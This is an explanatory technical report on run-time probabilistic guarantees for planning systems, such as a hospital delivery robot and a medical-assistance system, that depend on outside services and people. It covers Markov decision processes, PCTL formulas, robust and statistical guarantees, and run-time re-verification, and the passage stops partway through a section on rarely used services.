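# Run-time guarantees for planning systems that depend on other services and people

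## What a run-time guarantee is and what it rests on

A run-time guarantee is a statement about a system's future behaviour that holds if its stated assumptions hold. Software computes, updates or enforces the guarantee while the system operates. The systems discussed here are planners, which are programs that choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner's environment is everything outside its control that affects the outcome, such as the web services it calls, other machines and the people nearby. Engineers have proved properties of planners before release for decades, but run-time guarantees exist because the environment keeps changing after the proof is finished.

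Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry blood samples from a ward to a laboratory two floors down. The robot can request a lift through a network service run by the lift's manufacturer, or take a longer route along a corridor and a ramp that nurses use all day. The hospital requires each sample to arrive in usable condition with probability at least 0.95. Engineers calculate from the lift service's past record that the robot will meet this target, and they approve the robot. Six months later, the manufacturer moves the service to new servers and more requests start to fail. The robot no longer meets the target, even though nobody has changed it and the original calculation was correct. It will keep requesting the lift unless somebody has equipped it to detect the increase in failures.

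Something close to this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a human helper to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had set up the confirmation checks in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, about 70 dispatchers serve the global fleet at any one time, and the city had 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. CBS also reported that the mobile network failed,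 so it is hard to tell how much of the waiting came from the queue and how much from lost contact. Either way, the arrangement depended on requests arriving a few at a time and on cars being able to reach someone who could answer. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should now demand proof that the fleet could handle an earthquake.

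### Specification, domain assumptions, requirements

There is a compact way to write down what went wrong in both cases. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, take it from a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson on how to write software requirements:

S, D ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means that whenever the statements on the left are true, the one on the right is also true. R stands for the requirements, which are what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification of what the machine must do. D is the set of domain assumptions, the statements about the environment that the guarantee depends on. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, Zave and Jackson distinguish them by grammatical mood. R and S express wishes, while D is meant to describe the environment as it is, with or without the machine.

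For the hospital robot, R is the 0.95 requirement. S is the robot's routine of requesting the lift, and requesting it again if no answer comes. D includes the lift service's record of granting requests. S alone cannot imply R, because no instruction to the robot can make somebody else's lift arrive, so D has to supply the missing information about the lift. S and D must also be consistent, because contradictory statements imply anything, including R.

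A guarantee of this form can fail in three ways. The robot's code may contain a bug, so that the robot does not do what S specifies. R may be wrong, for example because the hospital specified arrival times but forgot that samples spoil in the heat. Or the environment may stop behaving as D describes. Developers traditionally dealt with all three by changing the software, testing it and releasing it again. That is too slow for a system that has to run continuously. Calinescu and colleagues concentrate on changes in D, which they attribute to developers knowing too little about the environment when they write the software and to the environment varying while the software runs. Most run-time methods share that focus, which leaves many problems uncovered. Monitoring the lift service, for example, will not reveal that the hospital forgot about the heat.

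*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes the same dependence in terms of proofs. An engineer proves something about a model, and the result applies to the real machine only if the assumptions linking the two hold. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The robot might still deliver 97 samples in 100, but nobody would be justified in promising that it will.

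Li and colleagues also extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, published between 2014 and 2024, and sorted them by type. Of the labels they assigned, 53.8% concerned the model itself, such as its mathematical form or its fidelity to the machine. Only 7.1% concerned the surrounding world and other agents, and even fewer concerned human behaviour, partly because the survey excluded research on human interaction. Even so, the papers state assumptions about their models much more often than assumptions about the outside parties that can make those models wrong.

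### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

The simplest model that can produce a number like 0.95 is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

We can model the robot with three states: *waiting*, *delivered* and *failed*. The last two are final. Each request to the lift service from *waiting* has three possible results. With probability 0.90, the lift comes and the sample arrives. With probability 0.08, the service doesn't answer and the robot tries again from *waiting*. With probability 0.02, the lift strands the robot between floors and the sample spoils.

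The probability of ever getting to a chosen state is called a reachability probability. Write p for the probability of reaching *delivered* from *waiting*. After one request the robot has either succeeded, or failed, or returned to *waiting*, where its prospects are p once more. So

p = 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × p + 0.02 × 0

which gives 0.92p = 0.90, and p ≈ 0.978. The robot clears the target. For models with millions of states, software usually gets to the answer by repeated substitution, a method known as value iteration. Starting from p = 0, the right-hand side gives 0.90, then 0.972, then 0.9778, and the sequence settles on the same value.

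A Markov chain has no room for decisions, and a planner is there to make them. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a set of actions, with a separate list of probabilities for each action in each state. The robot's MDP has one real choice, in *waiting*:

| Action | to *delivered* | back to *waiting* | to *failed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| request the lift | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| take the ramp | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |

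A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. In general, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it, a policy may consult the whole history and may pick at random. Once somebody fixes the policy, no choices remain and only the probabilities are left to work through, as in a Markov chain. If the goal is simply to reach a state, the planner can do without history and randomness: some policy that looks only at the current state does as well as any other. To find it, the planner gives the target state the value 1 and every other state the value of its best action:

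p(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Here the lift yields 0.978 and the ramp 0.96, so the best policy is to keep requesting the lift.

If the lift service deteriorates so that it succeeds 85 times in 100 and strands the robot 7 times, the lift policy drops to 0.85 / 0.92 ≈ 0.924, which breaks the promise, while the ramp still gives 0.96. A much smaller decline would also break it. With the no-answer rate held at 0.08, the lift becomes a worse choice than the ramp once its success rate falls below about 0.883, and it misses the hospital's target below 0.874. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) warn in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that the policies that look best are usually very sensitive to small errors in the probabilities.

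### Chance and not knowing the chances

The robot's numbers do not distinguish between two kinds of ignorance. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. A sensible gambler might put the chance of heads on a single flip at 50% for either coin.

In ten flips, the fair coin shows at least one head with probability 1 − 1/1024, or about 0.999. The other coin always lands on the same side, so its probability is either 1 or 0. Averaging those gives 0.5, which is wrong in either case. One flip of that coin reveals the result of every later flip, but even a thousand flips of the fair coin don't help predict the next one.

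The fair coin's unpredictability is chance, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is not knowing the true transition probabilities. More data reduces model uncertainty but not chance. Most real cases, such as a coin of unknown bias or a lift, involve both. If the engineers took their 0.90 from 90 successes in 100 requests, the true rate could well be 0.87, since a service with that rate has a more than 20% chance of succeeding at least 90 times in 100. At 0.87 the robot misses its target, so the promise could have been false on the day they signed it, even without drift.

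The line between chance and missing knowledge depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that somebody who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict it better than chance, so some of the apparent randomness would turn out to be missing knowledge. For a planner, where to draw the line is a practical decision about what to measure. The hospital can treat lift failures as random, or it can record when they happen and find that they cluster at shift changes.

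### Services, agents and people

The outside parties a planner depends on are difficult in different ways. A service, such as the lift system, has no aims, but it has a failure rate that drifts. How long a fault lasts also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent faults, which recur until somebody repairs them, from transient faults, which clear up by themselves, and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. The robot's Markov chain implicitly treated faults as transient, because it gave the second request the same chance of success as the first, but a second request won't help if the service is down for the day.

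Iannillo and colleagues tested AI assistants that carry out tasks by calling outside software tools. Existing benchmarks for such assistants rest on an unstated domain assumption that the tools answer correctly and on time. When the team injected faults into the calls, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with six times as many parameters kept no larger share of its score. The team took the mix of faults from problem reports on public code repositories, where people mostly report faults that persist. Because 91% of the mix was permanent, this was a stress test, and the drop does not predict how the assistants would perform in ordinary use.

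Even counting a service's failures can be hard. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a timeout that occurs after the server has already acted. If the lift is on its way but the confirmation is lost, the robot records a failure and books a second lift.

An agent has aims and chooses its actions. Suppose another company's cleaning robot shares the lift and is programmed by its operator to finish its rounds as early as possible. If the hospital recorded how often the cleaning robot occupies the lift and used that as a probability, the figure would describe the robot's behaviour under past conditions. If the delivery robot then started giving way, the cleaning robot's best plan would change, and so would the probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues conclude that MDPs cannot faithfully represent several players who each pursue their own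 goals, and they use models from game theory instead.

People combine both difficulties. Their habits drift, they have purposes of their own, and they react to the planner. A software agent may react too, but unlike a nurse's, its reaction follows from an objective that somebody wrote down. The ramp's 0.96 comes from a time when the robot rarely went that way. If the planner now sends every sample down the corridor, the staff may learn to step aside, or they may get fed up and park a trolley across the ramp. Either response would change the 0.96 that justified the new plan. People can also suspend the rules a planner relies on. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic by hand.

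While the system runs, a method can respond to such changes in four ways. It can re-check whether the current plan still meets the requirement, using fresh observations. It can re-plan, as when the robot switches from the lift to the ramp. It can enforce a safety requirement with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break it. It can also warn, using a monitor to report that the risk has risen or that an assumption no longer holds, so that a person or a simpler, trusted behaviour can take over.

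## How such guarantees are stated

Before software can respond in any of these ways, somebody has to write the requirement in a form it can evaluate. The hospital's 0.95 rule doesn't set a deadline, specify which lift failure rates the robot must cope with, or allow for errors in the engineers' data. The usual starting point is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for statements about Markov chains and MDPs that a program can evaluate as true or false.

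### Three formulas

P≥0.99 [ F delivered ]

The part before the brackets is a bound on a probability. The brackets contain a property that any single run of the system either has or lacks, and F means "eventually". The formula means that the robot eventually delivers the sample with probability at least 0.99. A robot that keeps requesting the lift delivers with probability 0.978, so the formula is false for that robot, but it would be true if the bound were 0.95.

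A deadline can be added to F. For example, F≤2 allows the robot at most two actions, which changes the best plan. Requesting the lift twice succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972. Requesting it once and then taking the ramp succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.96 ≈ 0.977. The ramp is the better second action because no time remains for another retry. Badings (2025) explains in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* that the best policy for a formula with a deadline may depend on how many steps remain.

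P≥0.99 [ ¬hazard U delivered ]

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot delivers the sample and stays out of the hazard until then. The hazard might be the stretch of corridor outside an isolation ward. A robot that never leaves its charger avoids the hazard with probability 1 but doesn't satisfy the formula, because it never delivers the sample. The formula places no limit on what happens after delivery, so the robot could drive home through the hazard.

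R≤4 [ F (delivered ∨ failed) ]

R bounds the expected total of some quantity, and ∨ means "or". If the quantity is minutes, the trip must end, in either outcome, within 4 minutes on average. The robot makes an average of 1/0.92 ≈ 1.09 lift requests per trip. If each request takes 3 minutes, the average trip takes about 3.3 minutes, so the formula is true.

The more natural-looking formula R≤4 [ F delivered ] is false, and would be false for any finite number of minutes, because the robot fails to deliver about 2% of the time. According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, part of the manual for a widely used program that checks such formulas, the expected cost counts as infinite whenever the system might never reach the target. Adding *failed* to the target fixes this, but a robot that quickly ruins every sample could then satisfy the formula. The hospital therefore needs both the cost formula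 and a probability formula.

In an MDP, whether a guarantee holds also depends on how the actions are chosen. PRISM treats P≥0.97 [ F delivered ] as a claim about every policy. The claim is false for the robot, because a policy that takes the ramp delivers with probability only 0.96. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this check verification and distinguish it from synthesis, which looks for one policy that satisfies the formula. Synthesis succeeds here, since always requesting the lift gives 0.978. Planning usually calls for synthesis, because the planner controls the choice of actions. Verification suits choices outside the planner's control, such as the order in which computers on a network respond.

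### Averages, tails and regret

An average can hide the outcomes that matter most. Suppose the lift takes 3 minutes on 95 trips out of 100 and 40 minutes on the other 5, while the ramp always takes 6. The lift has the better expected time, at 4.85 minutes, but if samples spoil after half an hour, the hospital should care more about the 40-minute trips. A guarantee on the tail of the distribution of trip times covers these slow trips. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, the average time over a chosen fraction of the slowest trips. For the slowest 5%, this average is 40 minutes for the lift and 6 for the ramp.

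Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the conditions that held. While the lift service works as it originally did, a robot that always takes the ramp has a regret of 0.018 in delivery probability. After the service deteriorates, its regret is zero. A robot that always takes the lift has zero regret at first and 0.036 afterwards. If the aim is to keep the larger regret small, the ramp is the better choice. However, a useless system can meet a regret bound, because when the lift and the ramp are both out of order, no sample arrives and every policy has zero regret.

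### How long the promise lasts

Robots that move among people usually plan a few seconds ahead, again and again, and their designers attach a risk limit to each plan. The risk limit, written ε, is the largest probability of violating a requirement that the guarantee allows over a stated horizon. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, looked at what this means for plans of 10 seconds. The lowest limit they found in earlier work was 0.001. At that rate a violation comes once in 1,000 plans on average:

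10 s / 0.001 = 10,000 s ≈ 2.8 hours

From US road statistics, they put human drivers below 10⁻⁷ on the same scale, and they argue that safety-critical robots need 10⁻⁸ or less. They also found that models learned from recorded highway driving are unreliable at limits that low. The same division gives

10 s / 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹ s ≈ 32 years

of continuous driving. That sounds safe for one car, but a fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock would have a violation about every 12 days.

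The division assumes that each plan runs for its full 10 seconds before the next one starts, and that every plan uses its whole risk limit. Many planners make a new plan every second and carry out only the first second of each. A limit of 0.001 over 10 seconds then guarantees only that the first second carries a risk of at most 0.001. If all the risk fell in that second, violations could occur on average every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

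In eight hours the robot carries out 2,880 ten-second plans, so a limit of 0.001 on each plan's chance of a violation allows up to 2.88 violations per shift on average. Whether the plans are independent doesn't change this average, but it does affect the chance of a shift with no violations. If the plans are independent and each uses its full limit, that chance is 0.999²⁸⁸⁰, or about 6%. If violations cluster on days when visitors crowd the corridor, most shifts could have none and a few could have many.

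For the hospital, the natural horizon is one complete delivery, called an episode. A five-minute delivery contains 30 plans, and adding up their risk limits gives a total risk of at most 0.03. This bound holds even if the plans are not independent.

A guarantee can also apply to an average over time. PRISM has an operator for long-run behaviour, which could express that the robot is out of service less than 1% of the time. That guarantee would still permit a three-day breakdown every year.

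Some guarantees are meant to hold forever, such as P≥0.99 [ G ¬collision ], where G means "always". A fixed risk limit per plan cannot support this guarantee if the robot keeps running. If every plan carries a collision risk of even 10⁻⁸, whatever happened before it, the probability of never colliding falls towards zero as the robot carries out more plans. The engineers would have to show that their assumptions rule out collisions altogether, or that the risk per plan shrinks fast enough to keep the total at most 0.01.

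### One policy for every environment, or one for each

The robot's formulas so far refer to one model with known probabilities. If the engineers are unsure how the lift will behave, they can require a formula to hold for every model in an uncertainty set, which is the collection of models that the planner treats as possible. To cover other agents, formulas in PRISM's version for games start by naming the players on the planner's side, and the guarantee then holds whatever the other players do.

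With several models, the order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose the hospital knows that one of two things is true this week but doesn't know which. The table gives the probability of delivery in each case.

| Situation | always request the lift | take the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| builders in the corridor | 0.978 | 0.90 |
| lift service failing more often | 0.924 | 0.96 |

Write M for a model and π for a policy. Then the statement

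for every M there is a π that delivers with probability at least 0.95

is true, because the lift meets the target in one situation and the ramp in the other. The statement

there is a π that delivers with probability at least 0.95 in every M

is false. Choosing at random helps a little. A robot that takes the lift on about 52% of trips delivers with probability 0.941 in either situation, but no policy can guarantee more than that on a single trip.

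A good policy for each situation is enough if the system can find out which situation it is in before it chooses a policy. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that carries coffee to a desk in rooms where a chair may stand in different places. The robot scans the room as it enters and then picks a route, so the manufacturer can prepare a different policy for each position of the chair. If the chair stands near the entrance, no policy reaches the target success rate of 99%, and the manufacturer can learn this before selling the robot.

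Separate policies are also much easier to compute. The work grows in proportion to the number of models and polynomially with their size. Deciding whether a single policy that ignores history works for all the models is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Andriushchenko and colleagues save further effort by grouping models that can share a policy. In one benchmark, their program took less than 30 minutes to find 246 policies that together covered 94 million models.

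A system that cannot see which environment it is in may be able to find out by acting. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, use a card game in which a deck has two copies of one card and one of another. The player wins by naming the duplicated card and may first draw as often as they like, with the same odds at each draw. Each deck has a policy that is certain to win, which is to name the right card, but no single policy is certain to win with both decks, because any series of draws can be misleading. A player who names the card drawn most often still wins with probability 0.67 after one draw, 0.74 after three and more than 0.99 after 51. The hospital robot can't experiment so freely, because every test of the lift may strand a sample.

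The engineers could also accept a guarantee that holds on average over the environments. If they think builders are nine times as likely as a failing lift service, always requesting the lift succeeds with probability 0.973 on average. This average is above the target, but the robot will miss the target for as long as the service is failing. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best guarantee for the worst environment equals the best average under the least favourable weights on the environments. A hospital that distrusts its weights can therefore plan for the least favourable ones.

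For some uncertainty sets the order of the quantifiers makes no difference. The robust value of a policy is its performance under the worst model in the set, and Parker writes the best robust value as

p* = sup over policies π of inf over models M of P(success under π in M)

where sup and inf are the highest and lowest values, or limits that the values approach. Badings notes that sup and inf can change places if the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest. For the robot, independence adds two more situations, one where both routes work well and one where both work badly. With builders in the corridor and a failing lift service at the same time, even the best policy delivers with probability only 0.924. It is then no longer true that every model has a good policy, so the two statements agree. Independence makes the calculation easier, but it lowers the guarantee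 from 0.941 to 0.924 because of a combination that may never occur.

### When the data mislead

A guarantee can also allow for misleading data. Suppose the hospital tests the robot on n deliveries and all of them succeed. If the true failure probability were above ε, the chance of this happening would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineers choose n so that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

where δ is the data-error probability, the probability that the data were misleading and the guarantee is false. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, they need 90 deliveries without a failure. They can then state the guarantee in two layers:

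with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the violation probability is at most ε

or, in symbols, Pr{ violation probability ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ. The inner probability concerns future deliveries, and the outer one concerns the test deliveries. Once the tests are over, the robot's failure probability is either at most 0.05 or it isn't. The 0.99 describes how often the procedure avoids giving a bad robot a pass.

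Reducing δ requires far fewer additional clean deliveries than reducing ε by the same factor. Dividing δ by 100 raises the number needed from 90 to 180, while dividing ε by 100 raises it to about 9,200. An ε of 10⁻⁸ would require 460 million. The letters are worth checking in the original papers, because Cheng and colleagues write δ for the risk limit that this report calls ε.

The inner layer may concern environments instead of single runs. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, tested a simulated drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles in unknown weather. From 300 sampled weather conditions, they derived a guarantee that, with 99% confidence, the drone's chance of success falls below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of weather conditions. Even in conditions that meet the 0.71 threshold, up to 29% of flights may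 fail. The measured share of conditions below the threshold was about 0.3%. Engineers can also discard the worst samples to try to guarantee a higher chance of success, but discarding five raises the 2.7% bound to 5.2%.

*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) bounds an expectation instead. With probability 0.99 over the training data, a controller's average success rate across new environments is at least 77.6%. A controller that always failed in one environment out of five and always succeeded in the rest would still meet this bound.

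Other methods produce one probability, averaged over the data and the test case together:

Pr{ violation, over a random data set and a random test case } ≤ ε

Guarantees for prediction regions, which are sets that should contain another agent's future behaviour, usually limit the failure rate, averaged over possible data sets, to at most ε. Suppose many hospitals each collect their own data, and ε = 0.05. The guarantee holds if every hospital's robot fails on 5% of deliveries. It also holds if 19 hospitals in 20 get a perfect robot and the other gets one that always fails. A two-layer guarantee with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 rules out the second case, because it allows at most one data set in 100 to lead to a failure rate above 5%.

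A two-layer guarantee implies an averaged one with a limit of ε + δ, here 0.06. An averaged guarantee implies only a much weaker two-layer one. From an average of 0.05, the hospital can conclude only that at most one data set in ten leads to a failure rate of 50% or more.

Both forms normally assume that future cases come from the same source as the data, so neither covers the hospital if the lift service changes after the tests. *PAC-Bayes Control* relaxes this assumption a little by giving a version of the bound that also holds for new conditions within a stated statistical distance of the old ones.

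### Types of guarantee

| Type | Promise | Main assumptions | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in one model | The system reaches the goal, or avoids the hazard until then, with probability at least p | The transition probabilities are correct and stay so | Value iteration |
| Expected cost | The average total cost is at most c | As above, and every run ends | Value iteration |
| Tail of the cost | The worst 5% of runs cost at most c on average | The model is accurate about rare, expensive runs | Compute or simulate the distribution of costs |
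| Regret | The policy does at most r worse than the best policy for the true conditions | The list of possible conditions is complete | Solve each case and compare |
| Long-run average | The system is in a bad state for at most a given share of the time | Conditions stay stable over the long run | Solve for the model's long-run probabilities |
| A policy for each model | Every model has a policy that meets the target | The system identifies the true model before it acts | Solve each model, or groups of similar ones |
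| One policy for all models | The same policy meets the target in every model in the set | The set contains the true model | Value iteration against the worst model |
| Any behaviour of others | The target holds whatever the other agents do | The model includes every action open to them | Solve a game |
| Two layers | With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the violation probability is at most ε | Future cases come from the same source as the data | Apply a statistical bound to test cases kept out of training |
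| Averaged over data | The violation probability, averaged over data sets and test cases, is at most ε | The test case is interchangeable with the calibration data | Measure past prediction errors on calibration data |

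## Re-checking a plan when the services it uses change

The simplest way to deal with a changing service is to repeat the original calculation with current figures while the system runs. Calinescu and colleagues call this quantitative verification at run time. The software counts how often each service fails and uses the counts to update the failure rates in its Markov chain. It then checks the requirements against the updated chain. If a requirement no longer holds, the software looks for a replacement service that would restore it, switches to that service, and resumes counting.

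### A medical-assistance system

Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate the loop on a system that supports patients through three outside services. The analysis service examines a patient's data, the drug service changes the prescription, and the alarm service calls for help. Patients can also set off the alarm themselves. When an analysis succeeds, its result leads to an alarm with probability 0.12. Otherwise the system changes the drugs or does nothing. The domain assumptions are the services' failure rates and costs:

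| Service | Failure rate | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| analysis | 0.0015 | 9.3 |
| drug | 0.0012 | 0.1 |

The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must be at most 0.005. The probability of any service failure must be at most 0.14, and the average cost of a request must be at most 10.

Write x for the failure rate of the alarm service and y for that of the analysis service. An analysis leads to a failed alarm if the analysis works, its result calls for an alarm, and the alarm call then fails. The probability is

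P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x = 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.00479

The requirement currently holds, but it fails if x exceeds 0.005 / (0.9985 × 0.12) ≈ 0.0417. Two more failures per thousand alarm calls would be enough to violate it.

The software keeps x up to date by Bayesian learning, which combines a prior estimate with new observations. The prior estimate p₀ has a strength n₀, which is the number of past calls it is worth. After n new calls with k failures, the estimate becomes

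x = (n₀ × p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) describes the updated estimate as a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed rate. The choice of n₀, the number of calls the prior counts as, can determine whether the requirement is met. Suppose 12 of the next 200 alarm calls fail. If the prior of 0.04 counts as 500 calls, the estimate rises to 32/700 ≈ 0.046 and the requirement is no longer met. If it counts as 5,000 calls, the estimate rises to 212/5,200 ≈ 0.041 and the requirement is still met.

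With the weaker prior, a single failed call raises the estimate to 21/501 ≈ 0.0419, which is over the limit. Three successful calls then bring it back under. A system that reacted each time the estimate crossed the limit would keep changing its alarm service because of chance.

Calinescu and colleagues distinguish between detecting a violation and predicting one. A failed alarm call can raise the estimated failure rate enough to indicate a violation. If the call followed an analysis, the system has detected the violation, because the requirement applies to such calls. If a patient pressed the button, the system has predicted it, because the failure happened on a different path through the software but the higher rate will affect the next analysis that needs an alarm. The prediction assumes that the alarm service treats both kinds of call alike.

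To choose a replacement, the software puts the figures for each available alarm service into the model and keeps the services that satisfy every requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes newer methods that can verify many configurations of a system together. The software checks every requirement because checking only one could favor a worse service. For example, if the analysis service failed 10% of the time, P would fall to 0.0043, since fewer analyses would get as far as an alarm. A planner that selected services only by P would therefore choose the least reliable analysis service. The limit on failures of any kind prevents this.

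When the system switches to a new service, it has no data of its own on that service, so it has to start from the provider's figures or other customers' experience. It also stops collecting data on the old service, so it won't detect a recovery unless it keeps sending test calls.

### A formula worked out in advance

Verifying a large model from scratch can take longer than the system can wait. Gerasimou (2016), in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, found that the basic method needed so much computing time and memory that it was practical only for small systems. The formula for P avoids most of this work because a program derives it once, before release, with x and y left as symbols. Each later check needs only a subtraction and two multiplications.

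The hospital robot's delivery probability also has a formula. If the lift comes with probability a and the service fails to respond with probability b, a robot that always requests the lift delivers with probability a / (1 − b). When the recorded values change to a = 0.85 and b = 0.08, the robot gets the new delivery probability, 0.924, from one division instead of repeated substitution through the whole model.

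For the systems that Gerasimou and Zhao tested, deriving the formulas took between a few seconds and about eight minutes, and evaluating them took milliseconds. Some models are too large or complex to derive formulas for, so the software has to run the full check after each change. To speed up that check, Calinescu and colleagues reuse earlier results for the parts of an MDP that a change doesn't affect, which cut verification time by a factor of up to 100. Gerasimou's versions of the check store recent results and work out suitable responses to likely changes in advance. A formula is valid only while the structure of the model stays the same, so the engineers need a new formula if the hospital opens a second lift.

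Formulas also show which figures most need accurate measurement. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, use them to calculate how strongly a change in each figure affects a requirement. In the medical system, a small change in x, the alarm service's failure rate, moves P about 25 times as much as an equal change in y, so x needs the more careful measurement.

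Gerasimou and Zhao run such formulas backwards to find a sensible prior. Their example is a fruit-picking robot whose operators know that about 80% of 200 past missions succeeded but have no record of the individual steps. Let u be the probability that a pick fails and v the probability that the robot then tries again. The robot gets into position with probability 0.9, so

success = 0.9 × (1 − u) / (1 − 0.9 × u × v)

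Many pairs of values give 0.8. For example, a robot that misses 20% of picks and retries after 56% of its misses does as well as one that misses 30% and retries after 79%. The method therefore returns a set of candidate priors, and a second known figure, such as average mission time, helps narrow the set. If the operators misremember the success rate, the priors will be wrong too.

### Turning counts into intervals

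An estimated failure rate of 0.04 could come from 1 failure in 25 calls or from 4,000 in 100,000. To account for the sample size, the software can replace the estimate with a confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. The requirement holds if the whole interval lies below 0.0417 and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the software doesn't have enough data to tell.

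The table shows four ways to calculate the interval for 40 failures in 1,000 calls, with δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number of calls needed to put the whole interval below 0.0417 if exactly 4% of them fail.

| Method | Interval for x | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.028 to 0.052 | 49,000 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.029 to 0.054 | 51,000 |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.083 | 617,000 |
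| Bayesian, with a prior of 0.04 worth 1,000 calls | 0.032 to 0.049 | 49,000 |

The normal approximation treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve. The interval extends 1.96 × √(x(1 − x)/n) on either side, and the available margin is 0.0417 − 0.04, or more exactly 0.001729. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.001729² ≈ 49,000

Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), so

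n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.001729²) ≈ 617,000

The second figure is more than 12 times as large, mainly because Hoeffding's interval has the same width for every failure rate. It has to be wide enough for a service that fails half the time, whose results vary far more than those of a service that fails 4% of the time.

The normal approximation gives a smaller figure but a weaker guarantee. A service with a true failure rate of 0.04 has a 13% chance of having no failures in 50 calls. The approximation then gives an interval from 0 to 0, so its 95% intervals miss the true rate at least 13% of the time in this case. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a record this good or better would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is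 the rate at which a record this bad or worse would have that probability. With no failures in 50 calls and δ = 0.05, the upper end solves (1 − x)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.071. The interval contains the true failure rate with at least the stated probability, whatever that rate is, and the method still needs far fewer calls than Hoeffding's bound.

A Bayesian interval covers the middle 95% of the values that remain plausible after combining the prior with the data. It is the narrowest interval in the table because the prior counts as another 1,000 calls. If the true rate has moved away from the prior, the prior shifts the interval toward the wrong value, and the interval may miss the true rate much more often than 5% of the time.

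Even 49,000 calls may not be enough to confirm that the requirement is met. If the true rate is 0.04, the observed rate will be above 0.04 about half the time, and the interval will then extend past the limit. The system would need about 135,000 calls for a 90% chance of confirming the requirement. If it tests only whether x is too high, it can ignore the lower end of the interval, which reduces the 49,000 calls to about 35,000.

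A running system has a further problem because it recalculates the interval repeatedly. Each interval has its own chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. Budde and colleagues show that even the Clopper–Pearson method loses its guarantee if software checks after every observation and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Among the programs they surveyed that estimate probabilities from simulated runs, ten choose their own sample size, and only two of those used a method with a proven error rate. One safe solution is to divide δ among the checks. With one check a day for a year, each gets 0.05/365, and the number of calls Hoeffding's method requires rises from 617,000 to 1.6 million.

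Average costs are harder to estimate than failure rates, because a rare and very expensive call can account for most of the average. Budde and colleagues simulated a system in which such an outcome was so rare that 500 runs usually missed it. The standard 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. No amount of data alone can show that the medical system's average cost is below 10 unless there is an upper limit on what a single request can cost.

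### Rarely used services and changing rates

If a clinic's patients and analyses trigger ten alarms a day, collecting 49,000 calls takes more than 13 years. A thousand such clinics could collect them in five days by pooling their records, but the average over all of them could hide a clinic with a poor network connection.

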